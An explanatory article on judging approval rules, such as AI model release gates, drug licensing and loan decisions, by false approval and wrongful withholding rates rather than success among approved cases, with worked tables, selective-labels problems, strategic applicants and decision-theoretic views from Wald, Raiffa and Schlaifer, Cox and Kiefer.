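# Evaluating approval rules over all outcomes rather than only approved cases

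## Approval rules and the rates used to judge them

An approval rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, that uses test results to decide whether to approve or withhold a candidate. The candidate may be an AI model that a company wants to release, a drug whose maker wants to sell it, or a person who has applied for a loan. A rule can err by approving a bad candidate or by withholding a good one. The failures of approved candidates tend to show eventually, but most withheld candidates never get the chance to succeed or fail. The usual way of judging a rule, counting how many approved cases turned out well, therefore misses the second kind of error. Evaluating a rule over all outcomes means counting both kinds of error, or estimating them where nobody can count them.

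OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company not to deploy an AI model whose capabilities reach a level it calls High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This is a loose approval rule because people have to judge what "sufficiently" demands in each case. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) studies a much tighter kind, in which a team runs hundreds of checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) through the same *k* automated tests and releases a checkpoint if it passes at least *r* of them. A bank that lends to every applicant above a certain credit score also uses a tight rule, as does a regulator that licenses a drug once it has beaten a placebo in a set number of trials. Tight rules are easier to evaluate because the same results always lead to the same decision, whereas a loose rule's error rates depend partly on who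 applies it.

### True status, test result and decision

In Pollanen's set-up, each candidate model either meets the requirement for deployment or violates it, whatever the tests show. The tests are imperfect, so a model that violates the requirement can pass a given test, and one that meets it can fail. The release decision depends only on the test results, so a model can pass every test and be released even though it violates the requirement.

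A refused loan cannot go bad, so its true status needs a definition. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses the statistical concept of a potential outcome, which here is what the applicant would have done with the loan had the lender made it. Refused applicants have such an outcome just as borrowers do, but nobody observes it. This approach assumes that the outcome depends on the decision itself, and not on how the lender reached it or what happened to the other applicants. That assumption seems plausible for small loans but is less obvious for AI models that compete for the same users.

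### One hundred candidates and Rule A

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 80 are acceptable and 20 are not. The developer doesn't know this split. Its procedure, Rule A, approves 72 of the 80 acceptable candidates and 4 of the 20 unacceptable ones.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Withheld | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

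Each rate people use to judge a rule is one number in this table divided by another. In the definitions below, the denominator is the size of the group named after "given".

| Rate | Definition | Rule A |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | P(acceptable) | 80/100 = 80% |
| Share approved | P(approved) | 76/100 = 76% |
| Success rate among approved cases | P(acceptable given approved) | 72/76 = 94.7% |
| False approval rate | P(approved given unacceptable) | 4/20 = 20% |
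| Wrongful withholding rate | P(withheld given acceptable) | 8/80 = 10% |

Someone about to use an approved model needs the 94.7%, which is the chance that the model is sound. Someone worried about dangerous models needs the false approval rate, which is the chance that a dangerous model is approved. That rate is one in five, which sounds much worse than 94.7%, though both figures reflect the same 4 mistakes. A team that has built a sound model and is waiting for the decision needs the 10%, which is the chance that a sound model is rejected.

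The 4 bad approvals are 20% of the unacceptable candidates, 5.3% of the approvals and 4% of the whole pool. Confusing the last two can do real damage. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which covers safety guarantees for AI systems that learn control tasks from recorded data, reports these two kinds of rate separately. Its theorem limits the share of all attempts in which the method certifies something that violates the safety limit, and this share stayed below the promised 10% on every task. But on tasks where the method issued a certificate in fewer than 5% of attempts, close to 100% of the certificates were wrong. Both results are possible because wrong certificates are a small share of all attempts when few certificates are issued. The theorem does not limit the share of certificates that are wrong, which is the rate that matters to someone relying on a certificate.

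Papers name these rates inconsistently, so it is safer to look for the denominator than to rely on the label. *Certified Safety Curation* uses "false certification" for the error as a share of all attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same term for the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful output produces none during testing, which is a false approval rate. D'Amour describes a "failure rate" from the literature on bail and lending whose denominator is the whole population, so Rule A's would be 4%. He also follows a convention that codes granting a loan as 0, so a borrower who gets a loan and defaults is a false *negative*, where many readers would expect a false positive.

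Pollanen calls the success rate among approved cases "precision", the false approval rate "false clearance", and the share of good candidates that the rule keeps "sensitivity" (90% for Rule A, or one minus the wrongful withholding rate). A formula ties the three together:

precision = (acceptable × sensitivity) / (acceptable × sensitivity + unacceptable × false clearance)

For Rule A this gives (80 × 0.90) / (80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.20), which is 72/76 again. The formula includes the sizes of the two groups, so the success rate depends on both the rule and the pool. The false approval rate and the wrongful withholding rate are each calculated within one group, so they don't change when the developer submits more bad candidates of the same kind as before.

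A low false approval rate is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) studies systems that generate an answer, check it and then decide whether to release it. It notes that a system that always abstains has no false releases, so it also measures how often systems release answers on tasks it classes as feasible. In its experiments, one method made no false releases on infeasible tasks at one setting and released answers on 77% of feasible ones. A more relaxed setting raised the share of feasible tasks answered to 99%, but also raised the false-release rate to 6.7%. Reporting only the zero would hide the fact that the system withheld answers on nearly a quarter of the feasible tasks. Pollanen likewise calls for measuring both how trustworthy a release gate's approvals are and how many good models it rejects.

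Expected loss combines the two kinds of error into a single figure by weighting each error by the loss it causes and averaging over all candidates and all test results. If a false approval causes a loss of 10 units and a wrongful withholding a loss of 1, Rule A's expected loss is (4 × 10 + 8 × 1) / 100, or 0.48 units per candidate. Someone has to choose these weights, and may not be the person who bears the losses. In D’Amour's lending example, the lender bears most of the loss from a default, while a wrongful refusal mainly harms the applicant.

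### What anyone gets to see afterwards

The table shows outcomes for all 100 models, but a real developer normally has only the top row once it has made its decisions. The 76 approved models are in use, and in time 72 of them turn out to be sound and 4 do not. Even this row may be incomplete for a while, since a loan takes years to run its course and a released model may have a flaw that no user has found yet. The developer knows that it withheld 24 models, but not how many of them were sound.

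It can therefore calculate the share approved and the success rate among approved cases, which is 94.7% regardless of how many withheld models were acceptable. It can only put bounds on the other rates. If all 24 withheld models were unacceptable, Rule A wrongly withheld none and approved 4 of 28 unacceptable candidates, a false approval rate of about 14%. If all 24 were acceptable, it wrongly withheld 24 of 96 acceptable candidates, or 25%, and approved all 4 unacceptable ones.

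Data of this kind have *selective labels*, meaning that the true status is known only for cases that received one of the decisions, usually approval. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017), whose main example is bail. We can observe whether a defendant fails to return for the court date only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are also not a random sample, because the judge chose them, perhaps using information that was never recorded, so we can't simply assume that the detained would have behaved like the released.

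*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome, Z is 1 for selected cases and 0 for the others, and Y is the value in the data. Y is therefore 0 for every unselected case, whatever the true outcome. An analyst who treats these zeros as true outcomes will count refused applicants as having repaid or as having defaulted, depending on which outcome is coded as 0.

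D'Amour ran into this as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. The company's data came from human loan officers. He could check whether a borrower had repaid if the officers had lent and the algorithm would have refused, but he had no repayment data for applicants the officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved. Those cases would have shown whether the company could lend to more people without losing money. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of the same gap in hiring, child welfare, policing, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

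Filling in the missing row requires *verification*, which means finding out a case's true status by some better means than the test itself. Medicine has the longest experience of this, and there the missing row is often the other one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Verification is by biopsy, which doctors recommend only to men whose PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. The men whom the test flags (the table's bottom row) therefore get verified, and there is little information on the men whom it clears (the top row). *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls the resulting distortion partial verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats it as a close relative of the selective labels problem, one that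 medical statisticians had been working on since at least 1983. A study of an approval rule thus has to start by identifying which row is missing. The developer can see the unacceptable models that it let through but not the good ones that it held back, whereas a screening programme has more trouble seeing the cancers that it let through.

### What counts as withheld

The bottom row of the table holds everything that the developer did not approve as submitted, including outright refusals, postponed releases, and releases to a small group only. OpenAI's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*) counts as withholding even if the model comes out later in a changed form.

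A model withheld from the public can still be in use, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains why the company offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work instead of making it generally available. Outside testers, including government organisations, also had access to evaluate it. Anthropic itself had used an early version widely since 24 February, six weeks before it published the document, following a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. The company says in a footnote that the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, were not the reason for withholding the model, so an evaluation of those rules should not credit them with the decision.

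A developer in this position needs separate approval rules for internal use and release, because a candidate may be acceptable for the first but not the second. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes risks that come from developing and testing models internally, and its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models at its top level, Critical, whether or not the company plans to deploy them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would let regulators block internal deployment as well as commercial release, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The headline refers to Anthropic's postponement of training for its next model, so there was not yet a finished candidate to approve or withhold.

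When a company uses a withheld candidate internally, staff can observe how it performs, whereas a lender can't observe how a refused loan would have performed. Staff may find failures that the tests missed, or find that the model does better than the tests suggested. But they observe it with the company's own users and under its own monitoring, so they learn mostly about internal use, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to public use.

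## Why the success rate among approved cases misleads

A high success rate among approved cases does not prove that an approval rule is good, though people tend to treat it as proof. The rate can be 95% even if the rule disregards test results, or if it fails to approve most of the good candidates.

Let b be the base rate, w the wrongful withholding rate and f the false approval rate. Good approvals then make up a share b(1 − w) of the whole pool and bad approvals a share (1 − b)f, so Pollanen's precision formula becomes:

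success rate = b(1 − w) / [b(1 − w) + (1 − b)f]

The formula is easier to think with as odds, meaning the number of good approvals for every bad one:

good approvals per bad approval = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − w) / f]

The first bracket depends only on the pool and the second only on the rule. Rule A's pool has 4 acceptable candidates for every unacceptable one, and Rule A approves acceptable candidates at 4.5 times the rate of unacceptable ones (90% against 20%). Multiplying 4 by 4.5 gives 18 acceptable approvals for every unacceptable one, a success rate of 18/19, or 94.7%. A large first bracket can make up for a small second one. The second bracket is also a ratio, so very different pairs of w and f can produce the same value.

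### Three rules that score about 95%

Rule B applies to the same 100 candidates as Rule A but is much stricter. Rule C approves all 100 candidates in a pool where 95 are acceptable.

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable / unacceptable in the pool | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 95 / 5 |
| Acceptable candidates approved | 72 | 20 | 95 |
| Unacceptable candidates approved | 4 | 1 | 5 |
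| Success rate among approved cases | 94.7% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| False approval rate | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| Wrongful withholding rate | 10% | 75% | 0% |

Rule C's 95% success rate comes entirely from the base rate. It approves good and bad candidates alike, so the second bracket equals 1 and the success rate is just the share of good candidates in the pool. In Rule A's pool, Rule C would score 80%. Rule A's score also depends on the pool, even when the rule stays the same. It would rise to 98.8% in Rule C's pool and fall to 33% in a pool with only 10 acceptable candidates out of 100, where Rule A would approve 9 good candidates and 18 bad ones. A developer whose success rate rises from one year to the next may therefore have improved its tests, or may simply have started training better models.

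When good candidates are rare, the tests must be extremely good at telling them from flawed ones to achieve a high success rate among approved cases. In Pollanen's example, there are 1,000 flawed models for every 10 good ones. For 99% of approved models to be good, the gate must approve flawed models at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it approves good ones.

Rule B has the highest success rate of the three, but it is so strict that it withholds approval from 60 of the 80 acceptable candidates. Compared with Rule A, it avoids 3 bad approvals but turns away 52 more acceptable candidates. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose a wrongful withholding does 1 unit of harm and a false approval does c units. Over the 100 candidates, Rule A's errors then do 4c + 8 units of harm and Rule B's do c + 60. Rule A does less harm as long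 as c is below 52/3, or about 17.3. At c = 10, the totals are 48 units for Rule A and 70 for Rule B.

We cannot calculate that crossover from the success rates of 94.7% and 95.2% alone. Ranking by success rate puts Rule B ahead however much harm a false approval does, even if it does no more than a wrongful withholding. The success rates also don't show that one rule approves 76 models and the other 21.

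The effect can be larger with many tests. In one of Pollanen's calculations, a gate runs 20 independent tests on each model in a pool with 100 bad models for every good one. Requiring 17 passes and requiring all 20 both give a success rate that rounds to 100.0%, but requiring 17 keeps 98% of the good models, while requiring all 20 keeps 36%. A team that maximised the success rate alone would require all 20, because in Pollanen's basic model a stricter gate always has a higher success rate.

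### Two different pools behind the same approvals

Comparing Rules A, B and C required knowing how many withheld candidates were acceptable. A developer that knows only what happened to its approved models can't make that comparison. The table below shows Rule A's actual situation next to a hypothetical one that would give the developer the same evidence.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and acceptable | 72 | 72 |
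| Approved and unacceptable | 4 | 4 |
| Withheld and acceptable | 8 | 23 |
| Withheld and unacceptable | 16 | 1 |
| Base rate | 80% | 95% |
| False approval rate | 4/20 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Wrongful withholding rate | 8/80 = 10% | 23/95 = 24% |

In World 1 the developer's tests help, raising the share of good models from 80% in the pool to 94.7% among the approvals. In World 2 they do slight harm, because the rule approves 80% of the bad models and only 76% of the good ones. The developer would have done a little better by choosing 76 models at random.

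Recording more approvals would not reveal the base rate of good candidates, b. Good approvals are 72% of the pool, so b(1 − w) = 0.72, where w is the share of good candidates rejected. Bad approvals are 4% of the pool, so (1 − b)f = 0.04, where f is the share of bad candidates approved. These two equations have three unknowns, so any base rate between 72% and 96% fits the record, with w = 1 − 0.72/b and f = 0.04/(1 − b). A thousand times as many candidates from the same pool would give more precise estimates of the 0.72 and the 0.04, but b could still be anywhere in that range.

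If the developer verified a random sample of the whole pool, including models it had withheld, it could estimate b and then solve for the other two. Pollanen makes a similar point about tests. Unlabeled benchmark scores are not enough to determine each test's error rates, how strongly the tests' errors are correlated, or the mix of good and bad models. Estimating these requires verified examples of both good and bad models.

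### Applicants who decide whether to submit

So far, the pool of applicants has stayed the same while the rule changed. But a drug company can decide whether to apply based on the regulator's standard. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) models this decision. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not. The regulator announces a test, and the company then decides whether to pay for the required clinical trial. If the trial costs C and approval is worth R, a company that cares only about expected profit runs the trial when its chance of approval times R is greater than C. A worthless drug has a chance f of approval, so testing it is profitable when f is greater than C/R. The regulator can therefore deter companies from submitting worthless drugs by keeping f below C/R.

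*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example. A trial costs $10 million, and the test approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect only $5 million from a trial, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million, a profit of $40 million, so it applies. If 20 ineffective drugs are tested for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are ineffective. The success rate among approved drugs is therefore 100% in the first market and 44% in the second, although the test is the same. Cutting the false approval rate to 0.5% would make it unprofitable to test an ineffective drug even when approval is worth $1 billion.

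How strict a real regulator has to be depends on what drugs earn. In lecture slides on the model, Tetenov (2017, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*) divides the average cost of Phase III trials (the last and most expensive stage before approval), $119.2 million, by the average profit on an approved drug, $802 million. The result, 14.9%, is the highest false approval rate that still deters companies from testing drugs they know don't work. This estimate is rough, since the $802 million is average research spending per approved drug. It stands in for profit because an earlier study found the two to be about equal. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, the limit drops to 2.7%.

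Bates and colleagues do a similar calculation for simplified versions of the procedures at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, assuming that trials cost $50 million. If the FDA requires success in two independent trials, it approves a placebo 0.0625% of the time, and the maker loses $44 million on average even if approval would bring in $10 billion. If the FDA requires only one success in two trials, it approves a placebo about 4.9% of the time, and the maker gains $444 million on average with the same $10 billion at stake. They call the second standard looser than the FDA's normal practice, but note that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without.

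These calculations assume that the company pays for one trial and can't try again after seeing the result. Tetenov notes that repeated attempts don't change the conclusion if each costs the full amount, since a bet that loses money on average still does so when someone makes it ten times. The conclusion can change if the company pays once and can keep collecting data until the results look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) handles that case by scoring the evidence on a scale where a worthless drug's expected score never exceeds 1, no matter when the company decides to stop. A worthless drug then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching a score of 100. If the regulator grants a $1 billion licence only at that score, a company with a worthless drug receives at most $10 million on average, which is no more than it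 paid to enter.

Under Tetenov's limit, a test that would approve nearly 15% of worthless drugs can have a perfect success rate, because everyone with a worthless drug is deterred from submitting it. The regulator can't estimate f from that record, because no worthless drug was ever tested. Its data now omit some candidates that it never received, as well as those it refused. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, an earlier version of the work, Tetenov (2014) describes these deterred applicants as "completely hidden from the regulator" and argues that there could be a great many of them, since anyone can think up thousands of useless proposals with almost no effort.

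A regulator that loosens its test because every product it has approved has worked may draw in weaker applicants. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) gives an example in which running a trial costs 10 and approval pays 25. One applicant in ten has a product with a 30% chance of being worthless, while the other nine each have a product with an 80% chance. Nobody applies until the false approval rate reaches about 16%, when the stronger applicants enter. The weaker ones enter at about 32%. The success rate among approved products, which can be calculated from the paper's set-up, falls from about 88% to 84% between those two points, while the pool of applicants stays the same. It then drops to about 42% when the weaker applicants enter. Almost all of the decline comes from the change in the pool, and the gradual fall before it would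 have given the regulator no warning.

The applicants in this example are unsure whether their own products work, which makes deterrence less reliable. In the $100 million case above, makers of ineffective drugs didn't apply because they knew for certain that their drugs were ineffective. A formula from Shi and colleagues implies that a company that isn't certain would still break even on a drug with only a 1 in 15 chance of working. Among 15 such drugs, of which one works, the test would approve an average of 0.8 effective drugs and 0.7 ineffective ones. The success rate among approved drugs would be 53%, compared with 100% in the simpler model.

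Still, 53% is a floor, and the regulator can calculate it without seeing any drug's outcome. This is the idea behind *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), a follow-up by Bates and colleagues. A company that pays for a trial reveals that it thinks the odds are good enough to justify the cost, so the regulator can put an upper limit on the probability that an approved product is worthless without a prior view of its own. This limit depends on the company being well informed, the regulator knowing what approval is worth to the company, and the trial costing something. Running one more checkpoint through an automated test suite costs a developer almost nothing, so C/R is close to zero and almost any bad checkpoint would be worth submitting.

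### Good candidates that never apply

A strict rule can also keep good candidates away. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) extend the model to companies that choose the size of their trials as well as whether to run them. They find a critical level of strictness at which companies apply only if their product is at least as good as what is already on the market. Making the test stricter than that prevents no more bad approvals and only deters more companies with good products, starting with those whose product is a modest improvement or whose market is small.

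The success rate is 100% at the critical level and at every stricter level where anyone still applies. Using rough public figures on costs and revenues, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the critical level for a cancer drug earning about $5 billion is a false approval rate between 10% and 20%. The conventional 5% would then be too strict for that drug, but its success rate would be 100%, the same as a better rule's. The estimate assumes that companies know how effective their drugs are, so it is a weak argument for changing the standard, but a much stronger one against judging the standard by its approvals.

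Even a regulator that follows up the applicants it refused can misjudge the effect of its test. Hossain and colleagues divide the good products that go unapproved into those the regulator refuses and those whose makers never apply. When the regulator loosens its test, the total number of unapproved good products falls. But the number refused can rise, because more makers apply, mostly with products only slightly better than the existing ones, and these fail more often. A regulator that counted only the refusals could see more good products failing after it had made the test easier, and might tighten it again.

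### When the success rate is enough

For someone who uses an approved product, the success rate among approved cases is still the right number. Patients don't take the drugs that a regulator refused, and an AI company's customers don't use the models it shelved. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* calls the failure rate among released outputs the "most user-facing notion of reliability" and treats it as the ultimate practical target. Its method controls the false release rate instead, because an answer's correctness is unknown when the system decides whether to release it. A separate result converts that rate into a limit on failures among released answers, but using it requires knowing the base rate of infeasible tasks and how often the system releases, rather than withholds, answers on feasible ones.

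The success rate also determines whether a rule is better than approving nothing. Rule A gives 18 good approvals for each bad one, so it is better than approving nothing as long as a false approval does less than 18 times as much harm as a wrongful withholding. For Rule B, the limit is 20. Rule B is therefore the best of the three options (A, B or approving nothing) only when the ratio of these harms, c, is between about 17.3 and 20.

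Comparing two rules by their success rates is safe only when both rules face the same pool and approve the same share of it. Suppose Rule D, like Rule A, approves 76 of the original 100 candidates, but 74 of them are acceptable. Its success rate is 97.4%, its false approval rate is 10% and its wrongful withholding rate is 7.5%, all better than Rule A's. When the number of approvals is fixed, a rule with a higher success rate must also have lower error rates, because each extra acceptable candidate it approves replaces an unacceptable one. Rule D is therefore better however serious each kind of error is, and the developer can tell this without knowing the base rate.

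A bank with a fixed sum to lend is in roughly this position when it compares two credit scores. It would still need repayment data for everyone each score would approve, including people its current score turns down. It could get the data by randomly assigning applicants to one score or the other without telling them which, so that neither score attracts a different kind of borrower.

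## Judging a rule before the evidence or a decision after it

A bank that compares two credit scoring systems is judging rules, before it knows how either will score a particular applicant. A loan officer who already has an applicant's score has to decide whether to approve that person. Statisticians have argued since at least the 1930s about whether the same standard fits both situations. One side judges a procedure by its average performance over every result the data might have given. The other side holds that once a result is known, the results that didn't occur have no bearing on what to do. The false approval rate and expected loss are both averages over possible results, so anyone who objects to such averages will object to much of the last two sections.

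### Wald's risk function

Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, made the case for averaging in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He treated a statistical procedure as a function that assigns an action to every possible set of data. The loss from each action depends on the true state of the world. The *risk* of a procedure in a given state is its average loss over all the data that state could produce.

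An approval rule's risk function has only two values. The risk is the wrongful withholding rate times the loss from a wrongful withholding if the candidate is acceptable, and the false approval rate times the loss from a false approval if the candidate is unacceptable. The table below uses a loss of 1 unit for a wrongful withholding and c = 5 units for a false approval. Its last column weights the two risks by the pool of 80 acceptable and 20 unacceptable candidates.

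| Rule | Risk if acceptable | Risk if unacceptable | Average loss per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Rule B (the strict rule) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Release everything | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Withhold everything | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |

Rule D from the previous section has a lower risk than Rule A in both states (0.075 and 0.50), but Rules A and B each beat the other in one state. Wald considered two ways of choosing in such cases. One is to weight the states by their probabilities, which favours Rule A over Rule B if more than about 54% of candidates are acceptable. The other is to compare only the rules' worst states, which favours Rule B (0.75 against 1.00). Wald also proved that, under fairly general conditions, any rule that no other rule beats in every state minimises average loss for some set of weights, or is a limit of rules that do. Someone who picks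 such a rule without stating a base rate has therefore still picked one that suits some base rate.

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has applied this framework to medical treatment since the early 2000s. In *Toward Patient-Centered Drug Approval for Treatment of Rare Diseases*, he argues that the FDA does harm by relying on hypothesis tests, because these limit the probability of an error without regard to its size. Suppose a drug would save 10 more patients in every 100, and a trial has an 80% chance of detecting this. The trial would miss the drug one time in five, for an average loss of 2 patients per 100. A drug that kills 1 extra patient in 100 would pass a conventional test less than 2.5% of the time, for an average loss below 0.025 patients per 100. The first loss is at least 80 times larger than the second, yet the conventional test is designed to prevent the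 second.

Manski would judge a trial's size by nearness to optimality, which he and Tetenov defined in earlier work as the largest average shortfall, across all the states thought possible, compared with always choosing the better treatment. A trial is big enough when that shortfall is below some tolerable amount. He expects this to allow much smaller trials, which matters most for rare diseases, where there are few patients to enrol. One could reply that drugs that save 10 patients in 100 are much rarer than drugs that do nothing, and that a worst-case criterion doesn't account for this.

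### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out how to value a test before running it. They called the method preposterior analysis because it considers the posterior probabilities (those that take the result into account) before there is a result. For each possible result, the analyst works out how likely it is, what it would imply about the candidate, and which action would then have the lowest expected loss. The test's value is the expected loss from the best action without the test minus the average of these losses, weighted by how likely each result is.

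Suppose a developer with Rule A's pool releases every candidate unless a test stops it. With c = 5, releasing all 100 candidates produces a loss of 20 × 5 = 100 units. Rule A produces a loss of 4 × 5 + 8 × 1 = 28 units, which is 72 fewer. The difference comes from the 24 withheld candidates. Withholding the 16 bad ones avoids 80 units of harm, and withholding the 8 good ones gives up 8 units of benefit. The 76 approved candidates don't affect this difference because the developer would have released them anyway. The developer will see the 4 failures that Rule A let through but not the 16 that it prevented.

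A developer that withholds every candidate unless a test clears it would lose 80 units without the test, one for each good candidate. Rule A now saves 52 units, all from the approved candidates. The 72 good releases gain 72 units, and the 4 bad ones lose 20, at 5 units each. The developer can therefore calculate the saving from its release record alone. The rule and the pool are the same in both cases, but the default determines whether the benefit is in the row the developer can observe.

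Raiffa and Schlaifer compare the test with the better of the two defaults, which at c = 5 is to withhold. By their definition, the test is worth 52 units, or 0.52 per candidate, and a developer shouldn't pay more than that to run it. Quoting 72 would credit the test with 20 units that the developer could save just by changing its default.

The test's value also depends on whether its result could change the decision. If the loss from a false approval is more than 18 units, the developer should reject even a candidate that passes. If the loss is less than half a unit, the developer should approve even a candidate that fails. In both cases the test has no value, although its error rates are unchanged. Its value is highest, at 56 units, when c = 4, where a developer without a test would be indifferent between approving and rejecting.

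### Once the result is in

Someone who already has a test result may see no reason to consider other possible results, since the candidate has already passed or failed. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University who advised the FDA on its new guidance, says the question researchers really care about is "given the data, what's the chance the treatment works?" (quoted in Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs*). On this view, how often the same test would give a wrong result in other cases matters only as far as it affects that chance.

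David Cox, a British statistician, published the best-known example in 1958. A laboratory has two measuring instruments, one much more precise than the other, and tosses a coin to decide which to use. Once it knows which one it used, should it report that instrument's precision or the average precision of the coin-tossing procedure?

To adapt Cox's calculation to approvals, suppose a product's true effect is either 0 (worthless) or 10, and the instruments' typical errors are 1 and 10. A regulator wants to approve no more than 5% of worthless products overall. The test that approves the most working products within that limit requires a reading above about 5.1 on the precise instrument and about 12.8 on the imprecise one. It approves almost no worthless products measured with the precise instrument and 10% of those measured with the imprecise one, an average of 5%.

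The 5% is of little use to a buyer who knows that the imprecise instrument measured a product. If half of all products work, then about 20% of those approved using the imprecise instrument don't work, and practically all of those approved using the precise one do. The overall failure rate among approved products is 6.7%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Cox accepted the average for someone who wants a procedure with known long-run properties, but thought it plainly unsuitable for someone who wants to know what can be learned from the data in hand.

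In the 1970s, the American statistician Jack Kiefer proposed a compromise he called conditional confidence. The analyst sorts the possible results into groups before seeing the data, then reports the error rate for the group that contains the actual result. Suppose Rule A's tests have four possible results, including two kinds of pass, and Rule A approves both kinds.

| Test result | Acceptable | Unacceptable | P(acceptable given result) |
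|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 54 | 1 | 98% |
| Narrow pass | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Narrow fail | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Clear fail | 2 | 13 | 13% |

Of the 20 unacceptable candidates, 14 get a clear result, and Rule A approves 1 of them (7%). The other 6 get a narrow result, and Rule A approves 3 of them (50%). The overall false approval rate of 20% is a weighted average of these two rates. Both group rates are still long-run frequencies that don't depend on the base rate, which is why the approach appealed to Kiefer. The weakness is that someone has to choose the groups, and a different grouping gives different rates for the same result.

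Bayesian statisticians go further and condition on the exact result. They start from a *prior*, the probability before the test (here the base rate), and update it to a posterior, shown in the last column of the table. A customer deciding whether to use a model that passed narrowly should go by the 86%, not the 94.7% success rate across all of Rule A's approvals.

### Where the two views agree

The two sides disagree more about what to report than about decisions. For each result, the next table gives the total loss from approving all the candidates with that result and from withholding them all, again at c = 5.

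| Test result | Loss if approved | Loss if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 5 | 54 |
| Narrow pass | 15 | 18 |
| Narrow fail | 15 | 6 |
| Clear fail | 65 | 2 |

Someone who waits for the result and then takes the action with the smaller loss will approve after both kinds of pass and withhold approval after both kinds of fail. The losses add up to 5 + 15 + 6 + 2 = 28, which is Rule A's total. Someone who compares rules in advance has 16 to choose from, since each of the four results can lead to either decision. None of the 16 can have a total loss below 28, because 28 is already the sum of the smaller loss in each row.

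In general, where r is a test result and d(r) is the decision it leads to:

average loss = sum over all r of P(r) × expected loss from d(r) given r

Each term in the sum depends only on the decision at one result, so minimizing each term minimizes the sum. Raiffa and Schlaifer called the two approaches the extensive and normal forms of analysis, and they lead to the same rule if the prior and the losses are the same. At c = 5, that rule is to approve whenever the probability that the candidate is acceptable is above 5/6, or 83%. At c = 10, the threshold rises to 91%, so narrow passes should be withheld, and the total loss falls from Rule A's 48 to 36.

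In Cox's example, a reading of 12.8 on the imprecise instrument and one of 5.1 on the precise instrument are equally strong evidence, because each is about 2.2 times as likely if the product works as if it is worthless. A Bayesian who required that much evidence would use the same cut-offs as the coin-tossing test, which has a different error rate for each instrument. The seemingly more careful test, with a 5% error rate for each instrument separately, would approve a product with a reading of 1.7 on the precise instrument. That reading is more than 100 trillion times as likely from a worthless product as from one with an effect of 10. Cox was right that the 5% is a poor description of any one approval, but the coin-tossing test makes better decisions than the test that holds each instrument to 5%.

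### What they still disagree about

The agreement depends on a shared prior, and the parties often don't share one. An outsider who thinks only half of the developer's candidates are acceptable would give a candidate that narrowly passes a 60% chance of being sound, and would withhold it. The developer would put the chance at 86% and release it. Both are reasoning correctly from the same test. They can still agree that Rule A has a false approval rate of 20% and a wrongful withholding rate of 10%, because neither rate depends on the base rate. This is a strong reason for someone auditing another organisation's rule to ask for its error rates, especially if the organisation would gain from an optimistic prior.

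A cap on the false approval rate also protects against a wrong prior. If a regulator allows at most 5%, the developer can approve only the clear passes, and its total loss rises from 28 to 31. A Bayesian would consider those 3 units a waste, but if half the candidates are really unacceptable, approving only clear passes loses about 29 units per 100 candidates, while Rule A loses 55. The cap adds little loss here compared with what it can prevent, though that might not be true in another pool. The argument of the previous section doesn't hold under a cap, because the decisions are no longer separate. Approving one kind of result leaves less of the allowance for another.

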